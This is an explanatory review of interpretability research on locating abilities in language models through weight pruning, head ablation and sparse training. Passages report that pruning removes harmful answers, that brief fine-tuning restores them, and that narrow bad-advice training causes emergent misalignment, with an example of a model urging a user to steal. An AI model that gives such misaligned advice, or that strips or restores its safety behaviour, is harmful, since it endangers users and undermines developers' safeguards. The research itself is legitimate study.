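The pruned models gave almost no harmful answers, while their trivia and reasoning scores fell by four or five points. Pruning was less effective in the hardest condition, where the models couldn't fall back on refusing. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. In that condition, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of usable answers.

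The edge of the set wasn't sharp either. Removing the next-ranked weights instead also reduced harmful answers, though by less.

Pruning weights chosen using one type of harmful request also reduced harmful responses to other types. For example, the researchers scored weights on malware requests that didn't involve invading someone's privacy, then tested the pruned model on privacy requests. Nearly every pairing of harm types gave a large reduction. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the top-scoring weights for trivia questions.

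Requests about malware and hate speech call for quite different knowledge, so the shared weights probably don't store knowledge of either. Removing them also made the models much more cautious, and scores fell most on tests of following instructions. When asked for harmless financial advice, a subject close to things it had learned to refuse, Llama gave full answers 12% of the time after pruning, down from 86%, and refused 70% of the time, up from 2%. The Qwen models mostly answered, but often apologised first. So the removed weights may help the model answer any request that resembles those it has learned to refuse, whether or not the request is harmful.

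Earlier work by Wei and colleagues had found that refusal, too, depends on a small share of a model's weights.

### Producing harm and understanding it

A model that can't write a harmful answer might still be able to recognise a harmful request and explain why it is harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking pruned models to do both. The explanations remained good, although Qwen's score fell by more than a point out of five. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it now called about a third of harmless ones harmful.

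In ordinary use, this understanding would be hard to see. After pruning, both models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful.

The researchers then reversed the experiment, removing the weights behind explaining or recognising harm. No two of the resulting sets of weights overlapped by more than about 3%. Removing the weights for explaining harm cut Llama's explanation score from 4.6 to 1.2 but hardly changed its trivia score. In Qwen, removing the weights for recognising harm made the model answer that nothing was harmful. It kept most of its trivia knowledge, but its average on the reasoning tests fell from 66% to 51%. In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove this ability without breaking the whole model, so whether an ability can be removed separately can depend on the model.

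The weights behind harmful answers are few but widely scattered across the model's layers. Another experiment removed only those that fell within a run of neighbouring layers. In Llama, removing them from a run of 16 of the 32 layers had as much effect as removing the full set, but no run of eight layers tested came close. In the two Qwen models, even half of the layers wasn't enough.

A short round of further training on harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful behaviour. So little training can't have taught the models everything their answers then contained, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived the pruning. The recovery was incomplete, however, because some of the new answers had the headings and numbered steps of a harmful answer but no usable content.

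### Misbehaviour that spreads

*Emergent misalignment* is a related problem. A model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow field sometimes starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. After training on bad medical advice, for example, Qwen2.5-14B suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband should steal from him.

Orgad and colleagues used the same pruning method to see whether this spread depends on particular weights. They worked with three fields (medicine, extreme sports and personal finance) and followed these steps:

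1. Train a copy of the model on 5,000 examples of bad advice in one field.
2. Let that copy answer 1,000 further questions from the same field.
3. Use those answers to score the weights, and remove the top ones from the original model, sparing those that general tasks need.
4. Train the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples, and ask it eight open-ended questions.

A reply counted as emergent misalignment only if a judge model found it misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the field of the training data. The pruned models gave fewer such replies whichever field they were trained on. In most cases, removing weights chosen using data from one field also reduced emergent misalignment after training in another.

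The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the field they had trained on about as well as the intact models did, so the pruning didn't just stop them from learning. Removing random weights of similar size had no effect, and removing the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, which suggests that the two problems depend on different weights. The side effects varied, and Qwen2.5-14B lost a significant part of its coding ability when the researchers pruned it using the extreme sports data.

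The researchers removed these weights before the bad training began, when the model was still behaving well, so the weights can't have been storing the misbehaviour yet. They more likely gave the later training an easy way to change the model's behaviour on every subject at once.

### Facts

Orgad and colleagues tested whether their method could remove any ability they chose by trying it on factual knowledge. They scored weights using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions, then removed sets of various sizes. In all three models, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. They conclude that recalling facts relies on weights that many other abilities share, and that whether an ability can be removed separately depends on the ability rather than the method.

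The evidence doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. The judge gives higher scores to harmful answers that are specific and relevant, so a model that has lost many facts should score lower even if those facts were stored in separate weights. A better test would check for damage to an ability that doesn't need stored facts, such as answering questions about a passage.

Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, which removed components of OLMo-2 7B, damaged the model's recall of facts but spared reading and logic. It also damaged arithmetic, so it did not separate that ability from factual recall. Performance fell most on the tasks whose text had most strongly activated the removed components.

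That seems to conflict with MathNeuro, which removed maths and left most of the general knowledge that MMLU tests. The results may differ because MathNeuro spares the weights that the general test needs, while the curvature edit ranks components without reference to any task. Arithmetic and facts could share many weights and still each have some of their own, but only a method that subtracts one set of weights from the other would find those.

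SNIP's scores may also be why the trivia weights were hard to isolate. They are least reliable where the model's loss is near its minimum, as it probably is for answers the model produced itself. But the same method isolated Llama's ability to explain harm, also using the model's own answers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Does training make an ability separable?

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training separates harmful answers from everything else a model does. Before that training, nothing in particular makes a model handle a request for malware differently from a request for any other program.

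The researchers tested this on OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. For each stage, the table shows the largest cut in harmful answers they achieved while losing at most five points of trivia accuracy. The last column shows the results when the model couldn't refuse.

| Latest stage of training | Cut in harmful answers | Cut when the model can't refuse |
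|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 37% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | not tested |
| Training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

The separation grows as training proceeds, but the last column shows more than one kind of separation. After the model had been trained on example answers, pruning mainly made it refuse more often, and much of the gain disappeared when the model couldn't refuse. After it had learned to prefer some answers over others, pruning also damaged its ability to write the harmful answer.

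Other models fit the pattern. With the same limit on lost trivia accuracy, pruning could cut harmful answers by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 48% in the version without instruction or safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and pruning cut its harmful answers by only 12% when it couldn't refuse. In the pretrained Qwen models, the ability to give harmful answers was already easy to separate from other abilities, but these models also refused many requests, so their pretraining text probably included examples of refusals.

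This is good evidence that safety training and separability go together, but it doesn't establish the cause. Each OLMo-3 version has had more training of every kind than the one before, and nobody has trained a matching model through the same stages without the safety examples. Orgad and colleagues say that a controlled experiment is still needed.

Abilities were also easier to separate in larger models. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers couldn't separate the ability to give harmful answers from other abilities in the 1.5-billion-weight version. They could in the 7-billion-weight version, but trivia accuracy fell significantly. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models gave the best results. Pochinkov and Schoots also had less success with smaller models.

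Safety training can't explain the other cases. Christ and colleagues isolated maths in Phi 1.5, and coding was separated from general text in OPT, and both models had only been pretrained. The common factor is probably that maths, code and harmful answers all lead a model to use some of its weights in an unusual way. Maths and code look different from ordinary prose from the start, while a harmful answer looks much like any other answer until training teaches the model to treat it differently. By contrast, facts appear in nearly every kind of text, and Python appears in much the same contexts as other code.

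*SCALPEL* (2026) suggests that even more abilities can be separated. It reports that edits to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct aimed at 24 language tasks lowered performance on all of them except spatial reasoning, with much smaller losses elsewhere. But these edits are small trained adjustments to the model's matrices, not removals. Training can teach a model to fail at a task without changing whatever made it succeed, so these results are weaker evidence of where the abilities were stored.

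If training can make abilities separable by accident, developers might also do it on purpose. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to confine memorised text to chosen neurons. In each MLP, the researchers set some neurons aside and let repeated passages update only those, while all other text updated only the rest. The model performed worse than a normally trained one even before they removed anything. The damage to general performance from removing the set-aside neurons also grew as training went on, probably because those neurons were active while the others were learning, so the others came to depend on them.

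*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that sets aside some of the model's weights for text the developers may want it to forget. That text can't update the general weights. On text they want the model to keep learning from, the developers zero the set-aside weights, so the model learns to work without them. When training ends, they zero those weights permanently. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to lose a particular set of weights. The closest thing is dropout, but it switches off a different random selection each time.

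## Do abilities depend on particular attention heads?

Some abilities depend partly on particular attention heads. Researchers have removed much of a model's skill at maths, coding or rhyming by switching off five of its more than 500 heads, with little effect on its general test scores. But the five heads are not enough to produce the skill on their own, and they are harder to identify reliably than the size of the effect suggests.

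### Why the size of the unit matters

To ablate a head, a researcher sets its output to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Ablating one has the same effect as zeroing the roughly 524,000 weights that the head uses to write its output. Each of those weights may matter very little on its own. A researcher who ranks single weights could therefore correctly conclude that a skill is spread over half a million of them, while one who ranks heads could also correctly conclude that it depends on one head.

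A search over attention heads alone will also miss any part of a skill that depends on the MLPs.

### Early evidence that most heads are dispensable

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off one head at a time in BERT and in a translation model. The part of the translation model that reads the source sentence had 96 heads. Switching one off changed translation quality significantly in only 8 cases, and in 4 of those the translations improved.

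They then used the same idea as SNIP, but with an imaginary switch on each head instead of each weight, and removed the heads whose switches had the least effect on the loss. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply after that, even though most heads could be removed one at a time without much harm.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads by continuing to train the model during pruning. An English–Russian translation model lost 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence, and its BLEU score fell by only 0.15 from about 30. The heads that lasted longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. Because some of the remaining heads took over the functions of those removed, the experiment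 shows how few heads the task needs, but not how many the original model used.

### Finding five heads among a thousand

The obvious way to find the heads behind a skill is to switch off each head in turn, keep the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeat. Finding five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduced this to 100–200 by switching off many heads at once. Their method works as follows:

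1. Choose a test of the skill, such as 100 maths problems from GSM8K.
2. Switch off a random 1–5% of the heads and record the model's accuracy. Repeat this 100 or 200 times, switching off every head about equally often.
3. Fit a linear model in which accuracy equals a baseline plus one number for each head that is off. The fitting method, called Lasso, penalises the total size of these numbers, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.
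4. Take the five heads with the most negative numbers.

So few tests can be enough because each one switches off several heads. For example, if exactly one of eight heads matters, three tests can find it instead of eight. The first switches off heads 1–4, the second heads 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third heads 1, 3, 5 and 7. If accuracy falls in the first and third tests but not the second, the important head must be number 3. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, each test switched off about 20 heads, and 100 tests were enough even though each head was off only about twice.

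The method relies on the assumptions that only a few heads matter much for the skill and that their effects roughly add up. For example, if removing one head lowers accuracy by 10 points and removing another lowers it by 15, removing both should lower it by about 25.

The saving of up to 50 times doesn't count the evaluations used for tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of tests (100, 200 and 300) with three shares of heads (1%, 2% and 5%), then keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage when switched off. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, which is well below 5,120 but more than the 1,024 needed to switch off every head once and take the top five.

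### Do the effects of heads add up?

Removing attention heads one at a time can't always show which ones an ability depends on. If two heads do the same job, the model may keep the ability when either one is removed but lose it when both are, so testing each head separately would make both seem useless.

Bair and colleagues' comparisons show that the effects of removing heads add up only approximately. They ran the slow search in two ways, measuring every head again after each removal or measuring each head only once. If the effects added up exactly, both searches would choose the same heads. Removing the heads chosen by repeated measurement did more damage on all four skills they tested. The maths score fell by 55.4 points instead of 47.9, and the number of swear words the model wrote fell by 87.5% instead of 59.9%. The compressed-sensing method, which needs far fewer tests, came close to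 the better search on swearing (85.4%) but not on maths (48.4 points).

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of heads whose removal makes a model give a chosen answer with a probability above one half. In 50 of the 54 sets found, removing just one head was never enough, and in 37 sets, leaving any one head switched on undid the effect. Much of this pattern comes from the search itself, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the heads' effects don't simply add up. The search adds heads until the probability passes one half, then drops those it can spare, so the final set barely passes. Even if the heads' effects added up perfectly, the search would give sets that fail when one head is left on.

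### What five heads can remove

This table shows how much worse six models did at each skill after Bair and colleagues removed the five attention heads their method selected for it. The swearing column gives the percentage fall in the number of swear words the model wrote when asked for them, and the other columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Coding (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
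|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |

Removing the chosen heads lowered average accuracy on four general tests, including MMLU, by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a maths test, by 40.6 points, compared with about 6 points for removing five random heads. Replacing each chosen head's output with its average value, rather than zero, still reduced GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points. So most of the maths loss can't have come from losing a constant value that the heads supplied, whereas some of the damage from removing a super weight does come from losing a constant.

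Removing the heads chosen using GSM8K's word problems also cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. Two heads near the middle of the model account for most of its lost accuracy on GSM8K, about 35 points between them. Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same two in 2024 while studying how the model does sums. One attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. These two heads probably fetch the numbers for a calculation that other parts of the model carry out, so the model's failure at arithmetic without them doesn't mean that they store its knowledge of how to add.

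Bair and colleagues also found that the model did badly at the task when they kept only the chosen heads and switched off most of the others. These heads are necessary for much of the skill but not sufficient for it.

The exact list of heads is less certain. With 100 tests, the method's top five heads for maths included, on average, only a third of the five that ranked highest when heads were tested one at a time. With 300 tests, it included about half. Bair and colleagues think this is because only two heads matter much, and the other places go to heads with similar, small effects. The swearing results are the least reliable. The test has only 12 prompts, and the researchers used half of them to find the heads. For Qwen2.5-14B, the fall of 32.6% had a standard deviation of 30.2 across three runs.

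### Are skills more concentrated in larger models?

Bair and colleagues say that abilities are more concentrated in larger models, but their results don't show a consistent trend. Removing five heads damaged coding more in larger Llama models, but damaged rhyming less. Among the Qwen models, the middle-sized one lost the most on maths and the smallest lost the most on coding. Five heads are about 0.3% of the heads in Qwen2.5-14B and 1% in Qwen2.5-3B, so an equal loss does mean that the ability depends on a smaller share of the larger model's heads.

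*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. Removing heads damaged this ability about 30 times more in a Pythia model with 14 million weights than in one with 410 million. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so some of them may be able to substitute for others.

### Heads that every task needs

The search also found a few heads in the first two layers that matter for almost everything, which Bair and colleagues call *universal heads*. Switching off one of them in Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on coding and 38 on the general tests, but hardly affected swearing and rhyming. In one coding test, the model then answered every problem with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime.

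Removing universal heads, like removing super weights, ruins skills that have little in common. One universal head gives nearly all its attention to the first token, so it may help to set up the attention sink. Bair and colleagues left universal heads out of the results in the table, which partly explains the small losses on general tests. Removing the top five heads for maths without this filtering could do much wider damage.

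In the two smallest Llama models, the method found another kind of shared head when Bair and colleagues applied it to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing a single head reduced the score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but it did the same to MMLU, which uses a very similar question format. Scores on other general tests remained good, so the head probably handles something about the format rather than hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found no such head, and no set of heads they tried removing lowered WMDP scores much.

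### Removing heads to make a model better

If different skills compete for the same heads, removing a head might improve one of them. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models with about 3 billion weights. They switched off each head in turn and kept the ten whose removal helped most. Then they tried every set of up to three of these, 175 sets in all, and tested the best one on new questions. The table shows accuracy (in %) before and after the removal:

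| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 70.4 → 83.5 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 50.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 60.4 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 78.7 → 81.3 | 71.6 → 73.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

All twelve scores rose. SmolLM3's gain on arithmetic is far too large to be chance, and it can't come from fitting the questions used in the search, because the test questions were new. The other gains ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points, and some are weak evidence on their own. SmolLM3's gain on the coding test, for example, was eight more correct programs out of 500. The researchers tested SmolLM3 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the arithmetic gain might be smaller with it on.

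Scores that predict which heads are harmful don't reliably identify heads worth removing. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), removing heads whose scores suggested that they made spatial judgements worse mostly reduced accuracy in models that read images as well as text. But *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that code models made more correct predictions after losing a few heads with extreme positive or negative scores, though their performance collapsed after they lost a few hundred. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter avoided the problem by measuring the effect of each removal directly.

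### Why would training leave a harmful head in place?

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter answer this question with a toy model that learns two tasks at once. Both tasks include a signal U, which is +1 or −1. The model must ignore U to get task A right and add 2 × U to its answer to get task B right. Each task also has its own useful signal.

The toy model multiplies U by one number, whichever task it is doing. Task A needs that number to be 0 and task B needs it to be 2. If training gives the tasks equal weight, it settles on 1, because that gives the smallest total squared error:

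(1 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² = 2

Each task then has an average squared error of 1. Suppose one head does all the multiplying of U and nothing else. Removing it changes U's multiplier to 0, which lowers task A's error from 1 to 0 but raises task B's from 1 to 4. The total error doubles, so training to minimize total error would not remove the head, even though removing it would improve task A.

For this to work, U has to end up in a head of its own. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter prove that when training starts from very small random weights, each signal ends up almost entirely in one of the toy model's three heads. A signal's strength in a head is a product of several weights, so the signal grows fastest in the head where it is already strongest. Each signal is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the others, so the chance that neither of the other two signals shares U's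 head is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Task A would also improve if U shared a head with task B's own signal, but task B would then lose more.

This is a possible mechanism, and the researchers don't claim that it caused the gains in real models. A real language model can usually tell from the prompt which task it is doing, so it needn't settle on one compromise for both. If conflict between tasks does explain the gains, removing the heads that hinder arithmetic in SmolLM3 should make it worse at something else. The researchers could test this, but their main results give accuracy only for the task that each set of heads was chosen to improve.

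### Can neurons separate capabilities from single facts?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that researchers can locate a capability inside a model but not a single fact. They rewrote each of 1,000 facts in several ways and applied three existing methods for finding where a fact is stored. Different wordings of the same fact should lead to the same place, but the locations they found overlapped by only 37.3%, 32.7% and 7.2%.

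To locate capabilities, researchers scored every MLP neuron by its effect on the probability of the right answer, averaged over a dataset. When they split GSM8K in half and scored the neurons on each half, the two sets of chosen neurons in LLaMA-2-7B overlapped by 96.4%. The chosen neurons were only 0.14% of the total.

The comparison favours maths because each maths result is an average over hundreds of problems, which smooths out the peculiarities of any one problem, while each fact result comes from a single sentence. Results for a fact might be just as consistent if they were averaged over hundreds of questions about it.

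The neurons aren't specific to maths either. LLaMA-2-7B scored 0% on GSM8K before Huang and colleagues removed anything, so removing the "maths" neurons couldn't lower its score. Removing them did lower accuracy on two tests of judging emotion in text, by 16 and 37 points. About 40% of the neurons chosen using GSM8K were also chosen using each of these tests.

Huang and colleagues also trained parts of the model on GSM8K. Training only the chosen neurons raised its score to 25.8% after ten passes through the data, compared with 5.3% for the same number of random neurons. But the model still reached 25.1% when they set the chosen neurons to zero and trained all the others. Training only the chosen neurons is therefore an effective way to teach the model a new skill, but it can learn the skill almost as well without them.

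### Where does fine-tuning make its changes?

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, trained copies of Pythia-410M on maths problems (GSM8K), general multiple-choice questions (MMLU) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA) to find which components carry the gains from further training on one subject. Asiaee then ran a trained copy and the original on the same question, and replaced the activations of chosen components in the original with those from the copy, a technique called *activation patching*. Unlike ablation, which tests what a model loses without a component, patching tests how much of the gain transfers with a component's activations.

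By Asiaee's count, the model has 408 components: 384 heads and 24 MLPs. Patching five of them recovered 93% of the gain on MMLU and all of it on PubMedQA, but only 34% on GSM8K. Three to five of the top five were MLPs. Five MLPs are a small fraction of the 408 components but hold roughly a tenth of the model's weights, because each has about 32 times as many weights as a head.

The gain mostly did not reflect greater skill. Asiaee measured the probability that the model gave to the reference answer, including the token that ends it. That last token accounted for 89% of the gain on MMLU and about 60% on PubMedQA, so the trained copies had largely learned to stop after a short answer. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance, and on PubMedQA the trained copy answered "yes" to nearly everything. On GSM8K, the final token accounted for only 6% of the gain, and the gain was also the least concentrated.

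Finding these components didn't help much with training, either. Asiaee trained small add-ons to the few layers picked out by their top-ranked heads, and compared them with add-ons of the same size placed elsewhere. On GSM8K, spreading the add-on across every layer worked best, and randomly chosen layers did better than the layers the method had picked. On the other two subjects, the differences were too small to matter. However, the method picked layers without considering the MLPs, which had ranked highest in the patching experiments.

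### Two heads or 20 million weights?

In MathNeuro, Christ and colleagues found maths weights spread evenly over the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, while Bair and colleagues found that two heads account for most of the maths loss in Llama-3.1-8B. The findings are compatible, partly because MathNeuro's method of choosing weights makes an even spread likely.

The two methods also damage different parts of the model. MathNeuro's roughly 20 million weights come from both the attention matrices and the MLPs. Removing five heads leaves the MLPs intact, and in one run Llama-3.1-8B still solved 30% of GSM8K's problems, down from 78.5%. To do a calculation, the model has to get the numbers from the prompt, combine them, and write out the steps. Damage to any of these processes can stop it from reaching the right answer, so many quite different sets of weights can be necessary for the same skill.

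The two methods could be compared directly by running both on the same model and counting how many of the weights MathNeuro identifies lie in the heads that Bair and colleagues' method picks. If those heads hold far more than their proportional share, the weights are concentrated in particular heads even though they are spread evenly across layers. Otherwise, the heads probably matter because of the information that passes through them, even though few of their weights are specific to maths.

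## Are abilities easier to locate in models trained to be sparse?

Simple abilities are easier to locate in small models trained to be sparse. When researchers at OpenAI trained models in which nearly every weight had to stay at zero, they traced one task to 12 components and could explain what the main ones did. But these models need far more computation than ordinary *dense* models of the same ability, and it isn't clear how much we can learn from them about the dense models people use.

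### Why pruning a finished model doesn't untangle it

Dense models seem to represent more concepts than they have channels, so each channel has to carry several concepts at once. Researchers call this *superposition*. Suppose a model carries three concepts in two channels. It can represent the first concept as (1, 0), the second as (−0.5, 0.87) and the third as (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron with weights −0.5 and 0.87 can detect the second concept. Its input is about 1 for the second concept and −0.5 for each of the others, and its non-linear function turns the negative values into nearly zero.

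Removing the weight of −0.5 lowers the neuron's input for the second concept from 1 to about 0.75 and raises its input for the first from −0.5 to 0, which is on the edge of a false alarm. That weight helped the neuron detect the second concept and ignore the first. Real models have thousands of channels, so one weight could affect many more concepts.

Dense models may be less tangled than the example suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features.

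A finished model has already arranged its concepts across all its weights before pruning removes any. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning simplifies that arrangement in a vision transformer. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights with Wanda, trained the model further, and looked for the smallest set of internal activations that reproduced its decisions about each of 100 kinds of object. These sets averaged 15.0% of the activations in the intact model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models. The sets contained far fewer weights after pruning, but only because the whole model had fewer weights.

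### Keeping most weights at zero during training

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from 100% to its final value over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also zeroed all but the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the model.

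Each training step sets the smallest weights to zero, as magnitude pruning does, but the model keeps learning afterwards, so it has to learn to work with a limited number of nonzero weights. A zeroed weight still gets a gradient, and it can return if an update makes it large enough. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the aim was for each neuron to have a few dozen connections instead of thousands. With so few connections, spreading one concept over many channels uses up connections the model needs for other things.

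### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then looked for the smallest *circuit* that could do each task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The search works as follows:

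1. Give every node a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training data.
2. Train the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss. The usual target was 0.15, which means that the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

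At the same task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

This comparison favours sparse models, because a sparse model has fewer weights between any group of nodes. Counting nodes is fairer, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) does this for models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

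Gao and colleagues also switched off the nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One of the sparse models does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

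1. An opening double mark switches on one channel of the residual stream, and an opening single mark switches on another.
2. In the first MLP, two neurons read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it records that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it was.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the words in between.
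4. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and copies it to the last token. If the value is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Only some of these nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to interpret because their circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and some less important parts have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

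### Can the search find a circuit the model doesn't use?

Drori found several cases where the circuit was small and easy to explain but didn't match what the full model was doing. In one test, Drori turned the pronoun task into nonsense by making the right next word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect a model to contain a circuit for this task, but the search still found one of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes.

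Another test used sentences with two people, such as one about what Leo was doing when Mia urged "him". The pronoun should match the first name. In the sentences Drori used to find the circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On new sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they had followed the wrong rule.

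Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful, so Gao and colleagues' circuits might hold up better, although they acknowledge that using averages isn't a perfect test either.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's released sparse models use different circuits for the same task when the prompt template changes. An explanation of one circuit may therefore cover only one way of posing the task.

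### Can anyone explain a single weight?

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may belong to many circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict where the weight matters.

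They scored each function with two checks:

- **Recovery:** Zero the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters. This should undo most of the damage.
- **Inverse:** Zero the weight only where the function says it matters. This should leave most of the damage in place.

A function that picks out every position in the text would pass both checks perfectly but explain nothing, so the researchers rejected any function that picked out more than half of the text. To count as an explanation, a function also had to recover at least 75% of the damage in the first check and at most 25% in the second. For one weight in OpenAI's model, a function that only checks whether the current word is "import" or "from" passed with scores of 100% and 0%.

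Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each weight's best function on ten new samples of text. They did the same for two dense models, one of which had the same architecture as a sparse model and the same training data. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that they could explain:

| Model | On the text used to write the function | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
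| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

More than a tenth of the dense models' weights seemed to have an explanation on the original text, but almost none of those explanations held up on the new text. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes so little that the scores are mostly noise. This may also partly explain the gap between dense and sparse models, since a weight with a tiny effect is hard to explain whether or not it has a clear purpose.

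Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. Some may have a purpose that these functions can't express, because they depend only on nearby words. An explanation also shows when a weight matters, but not what it does. Still, the weights can be more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate explanations, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

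### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. GPUs handle scattered zeros inefficiently, and training still has to compute a gradient for every weight, including those set to zero. The researchers think models like these are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

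Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved its predictions and gave it smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is hundreds of times fewer than LLaMA-2-7B has. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, lists both this limit and the cost as unsolved.

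### Splitting a finished model's weights into sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid sparse training by rewriting the weights of an existing dense model. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

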